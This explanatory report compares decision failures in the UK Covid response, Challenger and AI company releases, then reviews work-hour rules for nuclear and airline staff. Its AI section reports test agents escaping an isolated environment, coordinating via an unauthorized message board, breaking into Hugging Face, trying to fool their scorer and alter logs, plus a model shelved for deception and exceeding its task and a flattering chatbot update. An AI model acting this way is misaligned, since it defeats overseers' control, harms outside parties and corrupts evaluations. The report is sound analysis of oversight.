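The evidence of indecision that autumn is firmer. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that Johnson announced England's second lockdown six weeks after advisers first recommended restrictions. On the morning of September 18, the head of the civil service wrote that Johnson was becoming more open to a short lockdown. By the end of the day, Johnson wanted to keep the existing strategy. Officials complained about such reversals in messages and diaries at the time, so their complaints don't depend on memory.

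Hallett also described a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the center of the UK government. An internal review in May 2020 had already found hostile ways of working, and people told the reviewers that colleagues talked over junior women or ignored them. Johnson told the Inquiry that the culture made no difference to decisions, and that an argumentative office was better than one where people quietly went along. He was partly right, since groups that disagree at the start tend to use their information better. But if the loudest people win the arguments, the group can still miss what its quieter members know.

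The Inquiry compared four governments facing the same epidemic. Hallett found no problems of culture or leadership in the Welsh government, and good working relationships in the Scottish one. Yet all four started with a flawed strategy and acted too late in March 2020. So that kind of delay can happen without a toxic culture, although such a culture may have made later delays in London worse. The comparison is imperfect because the other three governments relied heavily on London to lead, so their decisions weren't independent.

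A polite group can also fail to pass on dissent. The minutes of SAGE, the scientific group that advised the UK government during the Covid-19 pandemic, gave a single consensus view and left out minority opinions, so ministers who read only the minutes could think that every expert agreed. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, still judged the consensus approach effective on balance, because it spared ministers from choosing between rival experts and delayed advice by two days at most. She wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and explain what it was unsure about.

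A more serious loss happened before anyone wrote minutes, when advisers left an option out of their analysis. According to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE didn't model a lockdown until mid-March 2020 because its members didn't believe politicians would accept one. Similarly, a safety team that assumes executives will never agree to a three-month delay may not work out what the delay would achieve, and the executives then never consider it.

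### Failures without a comparison

All these inquiries began because something had gone badly wrong. Suppose tired teams make 60% of an organization's important decisions, and tiredness has no effect. About 60% of its failures will still involve tired teams, and an investigator who looks only at failures may conclude that tiredness caused them. If tiredness tripled the risk of failure, the share would rise to 82%. Finding tired teams in four failures out of four would be about 3.5 times as likely if tiredness tripled the risk as if it had no effect, which is modest evidence. Inquiries that become famous also aren't a random sample of failures.

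The discussion before Challenger had the same flaw. It centered on flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The pattern appeared when the Commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was below 1%.

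Nobody collected the equivalent data about managers. The Challenger appendix covers only the five days before one launch, and doesn't show how much the same people slept before the launches that went well. Hardy testified that the conference call was similar to many earlier discussions about whether a shuttle was ready to fly. If so, sharp questioning of engineers had often come before a safe flight, and engineers had probably raised many worries that turned out to be unfounded, which the Commission had no reason to list.

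Investigators also know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn the outcome of a historical episode see it as more predictable than others do, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Hindsight makes Boisjoly's warning look clearer than it could have sounded to someone who also knew about the leak at 75°F. Witnesses know the outcome too, and they have reputations to protect. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. That may well be true, but anyone in his position would probably have said the same. Memories differ even without such a motive. After an earlier call that afternoon, one Marshall manager believed that Thiokol wanted a delay, but his boss, who was on the same call, did not.

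Investigators' expectations can also influence their findings. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Synopsis*, the Columbia board decided early that the accident was unlikely to be random and that it would examine NASA's history and culture. Any large organization has budget disputes, ignored memos and unhappy engineers, so a board that looks for cultural failings will probably find some.

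Warnings written before the outcome avoid much of this problem. The Texas City supervisor's request for a second operator and the May 2020 review of the UK government are both examples. So are the observations of a group of reviewers who thought NASA had still not fixed its organizational problems after Columbia. In a report published by SpaceRef, they acknowledged having hindsight about earlier decisions but pointed out that they had written their criticisms before the next shuttle flew. That shuttle launched in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, which missed it. This result could not have influenced the reviewers' criticisms, though it doesn't prove they were right about NASA's culture.

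Inquiries are most reliable on who knew what and when, because establishing that doesn't require comparing the decision with ones that turned out well. The manager of the shuttle program did not know about Thiokol's objection. When Mulloy phoned him at about 11:30 p.m., they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level. This happened even though NASA's staff had completed every step of a formal review with four levels, written certifications and a final meeting the day before launch.

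## Release and testing decisions at AI companies since 2024

No public inquiry has reconstructed a decision at an AI company the way the Rogers Commission reconstructed the decision to launch Challenger. Outsiders rely on employees who talk to journalists, usually anonymously, and on what companies choose to publish. Nearly all the detailed cases come from OpenAI, which has had several serious incidents and published long accounts of them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments too, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story. Much less is public about who decided what at those companies.

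### Tests squeezed into days

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Staff received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team told the newspaper that one week had been enough to complete the tests but that this was not a good way to work. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, denied cutting corners, and pointed out that it had held back some features for more safety work.

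In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff testing GPT-4o had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, which suggested the model was safe enough. People familiar with the project said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. But OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated its persuasiveness as just inside the "medium" category, and OpenAI's rules allowed the release of models rated "medium". If that rating was right, the rushed tests may have missed something, but they didn't lead OpenAI to release a model it should have held back under its rules.

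The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do work that had once taken months, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. Some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 over six months said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If testers take 60 days on average to find a fault, with the same chance of finding it each day, a one-week test will miss it 89% of the time.

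OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may well be true, but automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and a fault that takes two months to find is usually one nobody thought to test for.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and people who were content with the schedule had little reason to talk to a reporter. Still, three newspapers reported similar complaints about two different launches, and OpenAI defended the short schedules instead of denying them.

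### The update that felt slightly off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on May 2 it published an account of the release decision.

Before launch, OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests, and users who tried it in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it could not measure what they described. The company considered holding the update back because of these doubts but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

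The testers spoke up, the people deciding heard them, and OpenAI mentioned no deadline, so neither silence nor haste explains this case well. The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who worried about cold O-rings but couldn't quantify his concern.

Many people like being flattered, so the trial would probably have produced favorable figures whether the update was better or just more flattering. The figures were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed and could hardly have settled the testers' doubts. However, OpenAI didn't say how often testers feel that a model is slightly off before a launch that goes well. If they report this before nearly every launch, ignoring them once was a more reasonable mistake.

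### Warnings about monitoring

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security followed. These emails are the strongest evidence of what executives knew. The account comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a story by New York Times reporters who saw the messages.

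The employees wrote the emails before anything went wrong, so hindsight can't have influenced what they wrote, but it can affect which emails become public. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and newspapers report the ones that preceded a disaster.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), another Chinese summary of the story, reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

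According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), employees also told the New York Times that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer make many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive is not deeply involved. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on releases, so the careful procedure for approving a launch may have had little influence on how the company ran its tests, where the danger turned out to be.

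### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several earlier occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

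| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July problems did not know about this |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Responders took the service offline and rebuilt it |
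| July 7 | No new warning | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another security alert | OpenAI found that its own models were responsible and began stopping the tests |

By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

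The advice on June 27 is the most important decision in the table, and OpenAI has not published the reasons for it. The responders already knew that agents in a test were communicating in a way nobody had intended. Stopping the run would have lost some test results, while letting it continue gave the agents another week before the service failed. The June alert was real. If it had also counted as one of the most serious, the 30-minute rule OpenAI introduced in August would have called for a pause regardless of how staff judged the danger.

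The failure to connect what staff saw in May with the decisions made in July looks like a hidden profile. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders in charge on July 5 still didn't grasp that it existed or why it mattered. They fixed the software weakness they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear. People may have treated the message board as an oddity that belonged to another team.

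The timestamps give a little evidence about haste and tiredness on July 5, a Sunday on a holiday weekend. Responders opened a security incident at 12:50 p.m. California time and had the rebuilt service running by 6:16 p.m. They worked fast, and in the afternoon rather than the middle of the night. But the service had failed late the day before, and OpenAI does not say how long anyone had been on duty.

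OpenAI also confirmed the two employees' concern, at least for these tests. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it during the tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make that system better at catching such behavior, so the older version might have done worse.

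There was a case for leaving the monitors off. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand and believed it would hold. The company explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on models that staff used internally, which it considered riskier. Monitoring also costs money, and OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. An executive who believed all this could have refused the employees' request after careful thought and still been wrong about the risk.

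### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a research group that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, to study how the agents behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at the company. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack.

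The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions. Most people had assumed they were looking for the answers to their test, but they already had a way to produce those. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considered the incident more than halfway to a full takeover by AI. Her estimate is a personal judgment, but she had read the agents' reasoning, and she took seriously events that on-call staff had let continue.

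The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI's investigation process and plans for repairs were outside the investigators' remit. The most independent account of the incident therefore covers in detail why agents attacked Hugging Face, but includes very little about why people let the tests continue. METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before this report came out, according to The Decoder.

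### Decisions to stop

OpenAI took the opposite approach that August and September. On August 7, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on test results from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the most dangerous level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. The decision was quick and apparently made in the evening, but it was probably a good one because the company treated doubt as a reason to be careful. The pause was also easy to reverse, which limits the harm a quick decision can do.

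After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. The two-week training pause that summer applied to reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI said the cost and delay were great but gave no figures.

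These pauses followed an incident widely discussed in the industry. They show that OpenAI can stop when the evidence is overwhelming and public, but not what it would do when only one team has seen a strange log file, as in May. The pauses were also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models later that month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

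OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

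*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within its authorized task and whether it honestly reports what it did. Comparing each model only with the last one can hide gradual drift, but in this case the comparison revealed the decline, and OpenAI acted on it.

OpenAI gave up a launch date and a product, so its leaders don't put every launch ahead of every safety concern. It may not have lost much, though, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and customers could buy a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. OpenAI also faced far more scrutiny that September than it had in the spring. Nobody has publicly reported who made the decision, whether anyone argued for launching, or how close the decision was.

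The GPT-6.1 decision also differs from the one about the flattering update in the quantitative results OpenAI had. The company launched the update in 2025 with good results, although some testers were uneasy, and didn't launch GPT-6.1 in 2026 after bad ones. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI has changed, because it may have become more cautious or may have relied on the quantitative results both times.

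### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for releases, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he thought necessary, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

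Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, finding the problems and then fixing them. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. But 凤凰网's article on his essay, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reports that he had never met a colleague there with experience in aviation or nuclear safety.

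OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," and it had just done both. Robinson's testimony still carries weight because he saw a dozen launches from inside, including the ones that went well, which gives it a broader basis than any single incident. But it is an overall judgment about pace and culture, and the published accounts of his essay don't identify a launch where more time would have changed the decision.

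At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The three disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies. They denied leaking to a news site and wrote that they had worked with outside groups within the mandates of their jobs. Wang wrote that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked.

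OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the information was, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Neither side says the company dismissed anyone for opposing a launch.

The letter gives mixed evidence about conformity. The three wrote that until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If so, fear of punishment is a poor explanation for the decisions of that spring and summer. They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They had an interest in saying this, and nobody has surveyed the staff who remain. But people may become more careful after a colleague loses her job even if they don't know exactly why, and a safety researcher who isn't sure what she may tell an outside tester will probably tell him less.

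### Competition as a rival explanation

Tiredness, haste and conformity make people worse at using evidence. But executives might understand the evidence well and take the risk anyway, because their company gains from a launch and other people would bear most of the harm.

Suppose that launching a month early would earn a company $500 million and add a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the launch is bad for the world overall. But if fines, lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $200 million and its expected net gain is $300 million. Its executives would still have a reason to launch even if they were well rested, read all the evidence and encouraged objections.

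Competition strengthens the incentive to release quickly. Two companies might both prefer that each test for another month, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both hurry. This would explain how leaders can sincerely ask for a slowdown while continuing to launch. Platformer reports that nearly 1,400 employees of tech companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

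According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, more than two dozen people told Axios in November about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether their strongest models were safe to release. Some staff feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model. Because the staff's fears concern what executives will do, they are weak evidence of why executives made earlier decisions.

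The GPT-6.1 decision is compatible with the competition theory. If customers and regulators are watching so closely that the company would bear half of the damage from another accident instead of a tenth, its expected loss in the example rises to $1 billion, and holding the model back becomes more profitable than releasing it. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory can explain a launch and a cancellation equally well. A better test would be a costly delay when a rival had just launched and no journalist was paying attention, though outsiders would probably never hear about it.

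### What the record supports

| Decision | Deadline | Competition | Silence or lost information | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching GPT-4o, May 2024 | Fixed date, one week for key tests | Google's event was a day later | No sign that staff hid doubts | Reports of 20-hour days |
| Testing o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Insiders blamed it | No evidence | No evidence |
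| Updating GPT-4o, April 2025 | No evidence | No evidence | Testers spoke up, but favorable figures outweighed them | No evidence |
| Answering the emails about monitoring, 2026 | Executives cited the release date | An outside expert suspected it | Employees spoke up | No evidence |
| Letting the hacking test continue, June 2026 | No evidence | No evidence | What one team saw did not reach the leaders | Weekend work, hours unknown |
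| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI gave up its October date | OpenAI gave up a stronger product | No evidence | No evidence |

Time pressure has the best support. Several independent accounts describe it, and in one case executives cited it in writing. OpenAI's leaders chose these deadlines themselves, unlike the deadlines imposed by a hurricane or an epidemic. A launch date limits what testers can find, but executives can change it. So the testers' haste and the executives' risk-taking may be the same event seen from two levels of the company.

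Competition is the most plausible reason for those dates, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. The timing of the GPT-4o launch and the complaints about o3 are consistent with it. So is the emailed reply about monitoring, in which executives who had heard the warning answered that the schedule mattered more. Nobody has produced a record of executives estimating the extra risk and accepting it. They may have made a calculated choice, or they may have dismissed the warning with little thought.

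These cases offer little evidence of pressure to agree. In most of them somebody objected, and the objection reached people with the power to act. This may partly reflect how the cases came to light, because an adviser who keeps her doubts to herself leaves no email for a reporter to find. The loss of information between teams is much better documented because of OpenAI's own account of the weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

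No account of any of these decisions documents how much anyone slept. The closest evidence is the reported 20-hour days in 2024, which would leave at most four hours for sleep and everything else. However, the people running the tests worked those days, and they complained about having no time to check their work. Given the long hours at OpenAI, tiredness plausibly contributed to some of these decisions, perhaps most of all to the advice given on a Saturday in June. But a well-rested executive could have sent the same reply about the release date.

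## Procedures that protect rest, workload and time

Federal rules limit how many hours key staff can work at American nuclear plants, which David Robinson wanted AI companies to imitate. Airlines have similar limits for pilots. No AI company appears to have published such limits for the people who test or approve its models.

### Hour limits at nuclear plants

The American rule, in eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, limits workers to 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days. They must get 10 hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in any nine days. A plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. The operator at the Texas City refinery, who worked 12 hours a day for 29 days, would have exceeded the weekly limit and missed the 34-hour breaks. Anyone working the 80 to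 100 hours a week that journalists have reported at AI companies would also exceed the weekly limit.

The rule still allows a sprint, since three weeks of 72 hours followed by three weeks of 36 average exactly 54. The nuclear industry had asked to average hours over a calendar quarter (Federal Register, 2011), which would have allowed a sprint about twice as long. When a plant shuts down for refueling or repairs, which is probably its closest equivalent to a product launch, the 54-hour average doesn't apply for the first 60 days. Operators then need only three days off in every 15, which on 12-hour shifts comes to about 67 hours a week.

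A plant can exceed the limits if it grants a waiver. Under eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions*, a manager must first determine that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem or keep the site secure, so a commercial deadline doesn't qualify. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work starts, and consider the worker's last 14 days of work and the time of day. The plant must record its reasons. The limits don't apply during a declared emergency.

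The regulator sometimes grants a whole plant an exemption. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* describes one that let staff at the Palisades plant in Michigan work shutdown hours for 60 days. In return, the owner promised a two-week rest period over Christmas 2025, with an average of no more than 48 hours a week. An AI company could similarly schedule a rest period when it plans a sprint.

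The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, applies its work-hour limits to selected workers whose duties directly affect safety and security, so most office staff aren't covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that an engineer who calculates the load on an emergency generator is exempt because a second engineer must check the calculation independently and a third person must approve it. There are no such checks to catch an operator's mistake in turning the wrong valve.

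By that reasoning, the on-call staff who respond to alerts need hour limits more than anyone else at an AI company. Executives who approve releases look more like the exempt engineers, because several people review the evidence before they do. But that protection is much weaker if the reviewers are all tired from the same sprint. Some fatigue rules do cover desk work. A version of a US Army Corps of Engineers safety manual on the training site OSHAcademy requires a fatigue plan when office staff work more than 58 hours a week.

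Any limit on working hours also needs a definition of work. Nuclear plants must count breaks as work unless the worker has a real chance to sleep, but they can leave out up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled calls from home. An AI company would have to decide whether reading test results at home at night counts, because if it doesn't, employees could easily work 80 hours a week under a 60-hour limit.

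### Duty limits for pilots

The first major revision of American limits on pilots' hours in 60 years took effect in January 2014, according to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2019). The new limits account for the body clock, so a two-pilot crew making one or two flights can be on duty for 14 hours if it starts at 8 a.m. but only nine if it starts at 1 a.m. Aviatize's *FAR Part 117* summarizes the weekly limits and rest periods, which the table compares with those for nuclear workers.

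| Limit | Nuclear plant workers | Passenger airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 16 hours in any 24 | 9 to 14 hours for a two-pilot crew, depending on start time and number of flights |
| One week | 72 hours | 60 hours of flight duty |
| Several weeks | Average of 54 hours a week, or minimum days off | 190 hours of flight duty in 28 days |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule | 10 hours, including a chance to sleep for 8 |
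| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in any 7 days |

The FAA (2024), which regulates American aviation, bars airlines from scheduling pilots beyond a daily duty limit and bars pilots from accepting such assignments, so the limit holds even for pilots who want to work longer. The same principle would help at an AI company, where many people work long hours because they want to.

An airline may exceed the fixed limits only under a fatigue risk management system that the FAA has approved as at least equally safe. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system* lists six required parts: a policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, crew monitoring, an incident reporting process, and an evaluation of how well the system performs.

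Airlines often also use scheduling software that estimates how alert the crew will be at each point in a planned roster, based on the time of day and their likely sleep. If it predicts low alertness during a landing, the airline can move the flight or add a pilot. The airline can then compare the prediction with crew reports or with sleep records from wrist monitors, and adjust the roster again.

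This process works best when hundreds of pilots fly the same routes every week. A release committee has perhaps half a dozen members and meets about a different model each time, so it would produce too little data to improve a schedule. Its members' fatigue reports couldn't really be anonymous either.

### Whether the rules work

The best evidence that work schedules predict mistakes comes from railroads. In 2006, Steven Hursh and colleagues used a scheduling model to estimate crews' alertness from their work histories in about 400 accidents involving human error and 1,000 with other causes. Human-error accidents became more common as predicted alertness fell, but the others did not. Having this comparison makes the study stronger than most accident inquiries, which look only at failures. But the study did not test whether legal limits on work schedules prevent accidents.

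The available figures for nuclear plants mainly measure compliance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* reports that waivers fell from 3,800 in 2010, the first year of the revised rule, to 338 in 2015. The group concluded that plants had learned to manage shifts within the limits, but part of the drop may be due to the simpler 54-hour average that the regulator introduced in 2011. Waiver counts are also a poor measure of how tired people are. The Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had the most waivers in 2015, with 69, but 54 of them were associated with a security exercise.

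Airline crashes are too rare to measure the effect of the 2014 rule. No crash of a scheduled American passenger airliner killed more than one person in the almost five years before the rule took effect or in the 11 years after.

From December 2017, most American truckers had to record their hours electronically, which made it harder to cheat. Alex Scott and colleagues found that drivers complied with the hour limits much more often, but accidents didn't fall. Drivers at small firms were also caught speeding and driving unsafely more often, probably because they had to cover the same distance in less time. The trials of doctors' hours suggest the same problem. Under an older NRC guideline, plants were supposed to avoid it by employing enough operators that they wouldn't routinely need heavy overtime.

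### Naps, caffeine, alertness tests and deputies

Naps help people stay awake. In a NASA study published in 1994, Mark Rosekind and colleagues let some long-haul pilots nap in their seats for up to 40 minutes while the rest of the crew flew. These pilots slept for about 26 minutes on average and had far fewer brief lapses into sleep near the end of the flight than pilots who got no nap. A nap won't make up for a month of short nights, but an executive who has been up since 5 a.m. could reasonably take one before an evening call, and should allow at least half an hour afterward to wake up properly.

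Extra sleep beforehand may also help. Tracy Rupp and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who spent ten hours a night in bed for a week coped better with three-hour nights the following week than people who had slept as usual. The study had only 24 participants, and few executives could spend ten hours a night in bed just before a sprint.

Caffeine only partly makes up for lost sleep. In a 2017 experiment by Tracy Doty and colleagues, 48 people spent five hours a night in bed for five nights and took either caffeine or a placebo twice a day. Caffeine kept them more alert for the first few days, but the benefit had disappeared by the end of the week. Michelle Stepan and colleagues found in 2021 that after one sleepless night, caffeine restored attention but did little to help most people carry out a series of steps in the right order. A tired reviewer who drinks coffee may therefore feel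 alert and still skip part of a checklist.

A company could also use a short version of the reaction-time test that sleep researchers use. The test is cheap and a good score is hard to fake, but it measures attention rather than judgment. People who have had only a short recovery sleep could pass it, since their speed returns before their accuracy. Each person would also need a baseline score taken when rested, because people differ in their normal speed.

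Suppose 3 of 10 reviewers are too tired to work well, and a fatigue test fails 70% of tired people and 20% of rested ones. On average it would fail 3.5 people, of whom 1.4 are rested, and pass 6.5, of whom 0.9 are too tired. The test might be worth using to decide who should take a night shift, but it would be a poor way to decide who may vote on a launch, particularly if a manager could use the result to exclude a critic.

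Deputies seem more promising because they don't depend on measuring anyone's tiredness. OpenAI's framework already lets the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision. A deputy helps only if she has slept, knows the evidence and has full authority to say no. So she has to skip some late meetings but still read the reports, and the company needs a good handover. If she expects the chief executive to reverse her decision the next morning, she will probably try to guess what the chief executive wants.

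The roster should also set in advance when the deputy takes over, so that a tired executive doesn't have to judge whether he is still fit to decide.

### Why asking people is weak

American airline pilots must state before each flight that they are fit for duty. This makes them take responsibility, but it does little to reveal chronic sleep loss, because people are poor at judging it in themselves. Someone asked for the same statement before the most important meeting of the year would also have a strong incentive to say they are fit, so that they could attend.

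An admission of tiredness is much more informative than a denial. Suppose that 40% of the people deciding on a launch are impaired, that one in five of those would admit it, and that 2% of the others would wrongly call themselves unfit. Someone who says she is unfit then has an 87% chance of being impaired, while someone who says she is fit still has a 35% chance, only slightly below the original 40%. A company should therefore act on every admission and give very little weight to a denial. A related rule in the eCFR requires nuclear plants to give a worker who tells a supervisor that he is too tired to work safely either a formal assessment or a break of at least 10 hours.

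Asking how long people slept is better than asking how they feel. In 2005, Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch suggested that people should have slept at least five hours in the last 24 and 12 in the last 48, and should not have been awake for longer than they slept in those 48 hours. An executive who slept five hours on Tuesday night and six on Wednesday night is an hour short of the 48-hour threshold, so she should hand over Thursday's decision or postpone it.

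These thresholds detect a night or two of short sleep but can miss sleep loss that builds up over weeks. Someone who sleeps six hours every night always has 12 hours in the last 48, and can pass from morning until evening every day. Yet in the experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people who spent six hours in bed each night were badly impaired after two weeks. A company worried about sprints would also need to look at several weeks of sleep or working hours, and people may misreport both.

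### Time to test and time to think

A minimum test period keeps a launch date set by others from cutting testing short. The period needs to start when testers have the version the company plans to release and the tools they need. If engineers then change the model substantially, testers should repeat some or all of the tests.

A useful minimum specifies how many people will test the model, what they will test and for how long, because a company could otherwise keep the same number of days and cut the team. Suppose eight testers working in different areas would together find a certain fault at a rate of 0.1 per day. They would have a 5% chance of missing it in 30 days. Two testers working at the same individual rate would have a 47% chance.

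Another option is to ban final launch decisions on the day the last results arrive. This gives people a night to sleep and a chance to reread surprising results, and a colleague in another time zone might spot something they missed. The delay is short compared with the months of work behind a frontier model. No study appears to have tested this rule for release decisions, but it should help anyone who was up the night before.

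A one-day wait would help people much less at the end of a sprint. In the experiment by Belenky's team, people who had spent five or seven hours a night in bed for a week still hadn't returned to their normal speed after three nights with eight hours in bed. Protecting staff in a sprint has to start weeks earlier, with shorter hours or more staff. The ban should apply only to decisions to go ahead, not to decisions to pause or withdraw a model.

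### Waiting periods for new models

Anthropic adopted a longer wait on November 30, 2026, for a different purpose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that the company might lengthen the delay.

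*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for legislation that would include a speed limit of this kind. Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, which a government agency could extend. He said he was concerned that AI might soon build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and neither of these reasons concerns staff fatigue.

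Most of the debate has therefore been about how much the waits would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if a company kept it up as progress accelerated, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days inadequate and argued that Anthropic should stop building such models.

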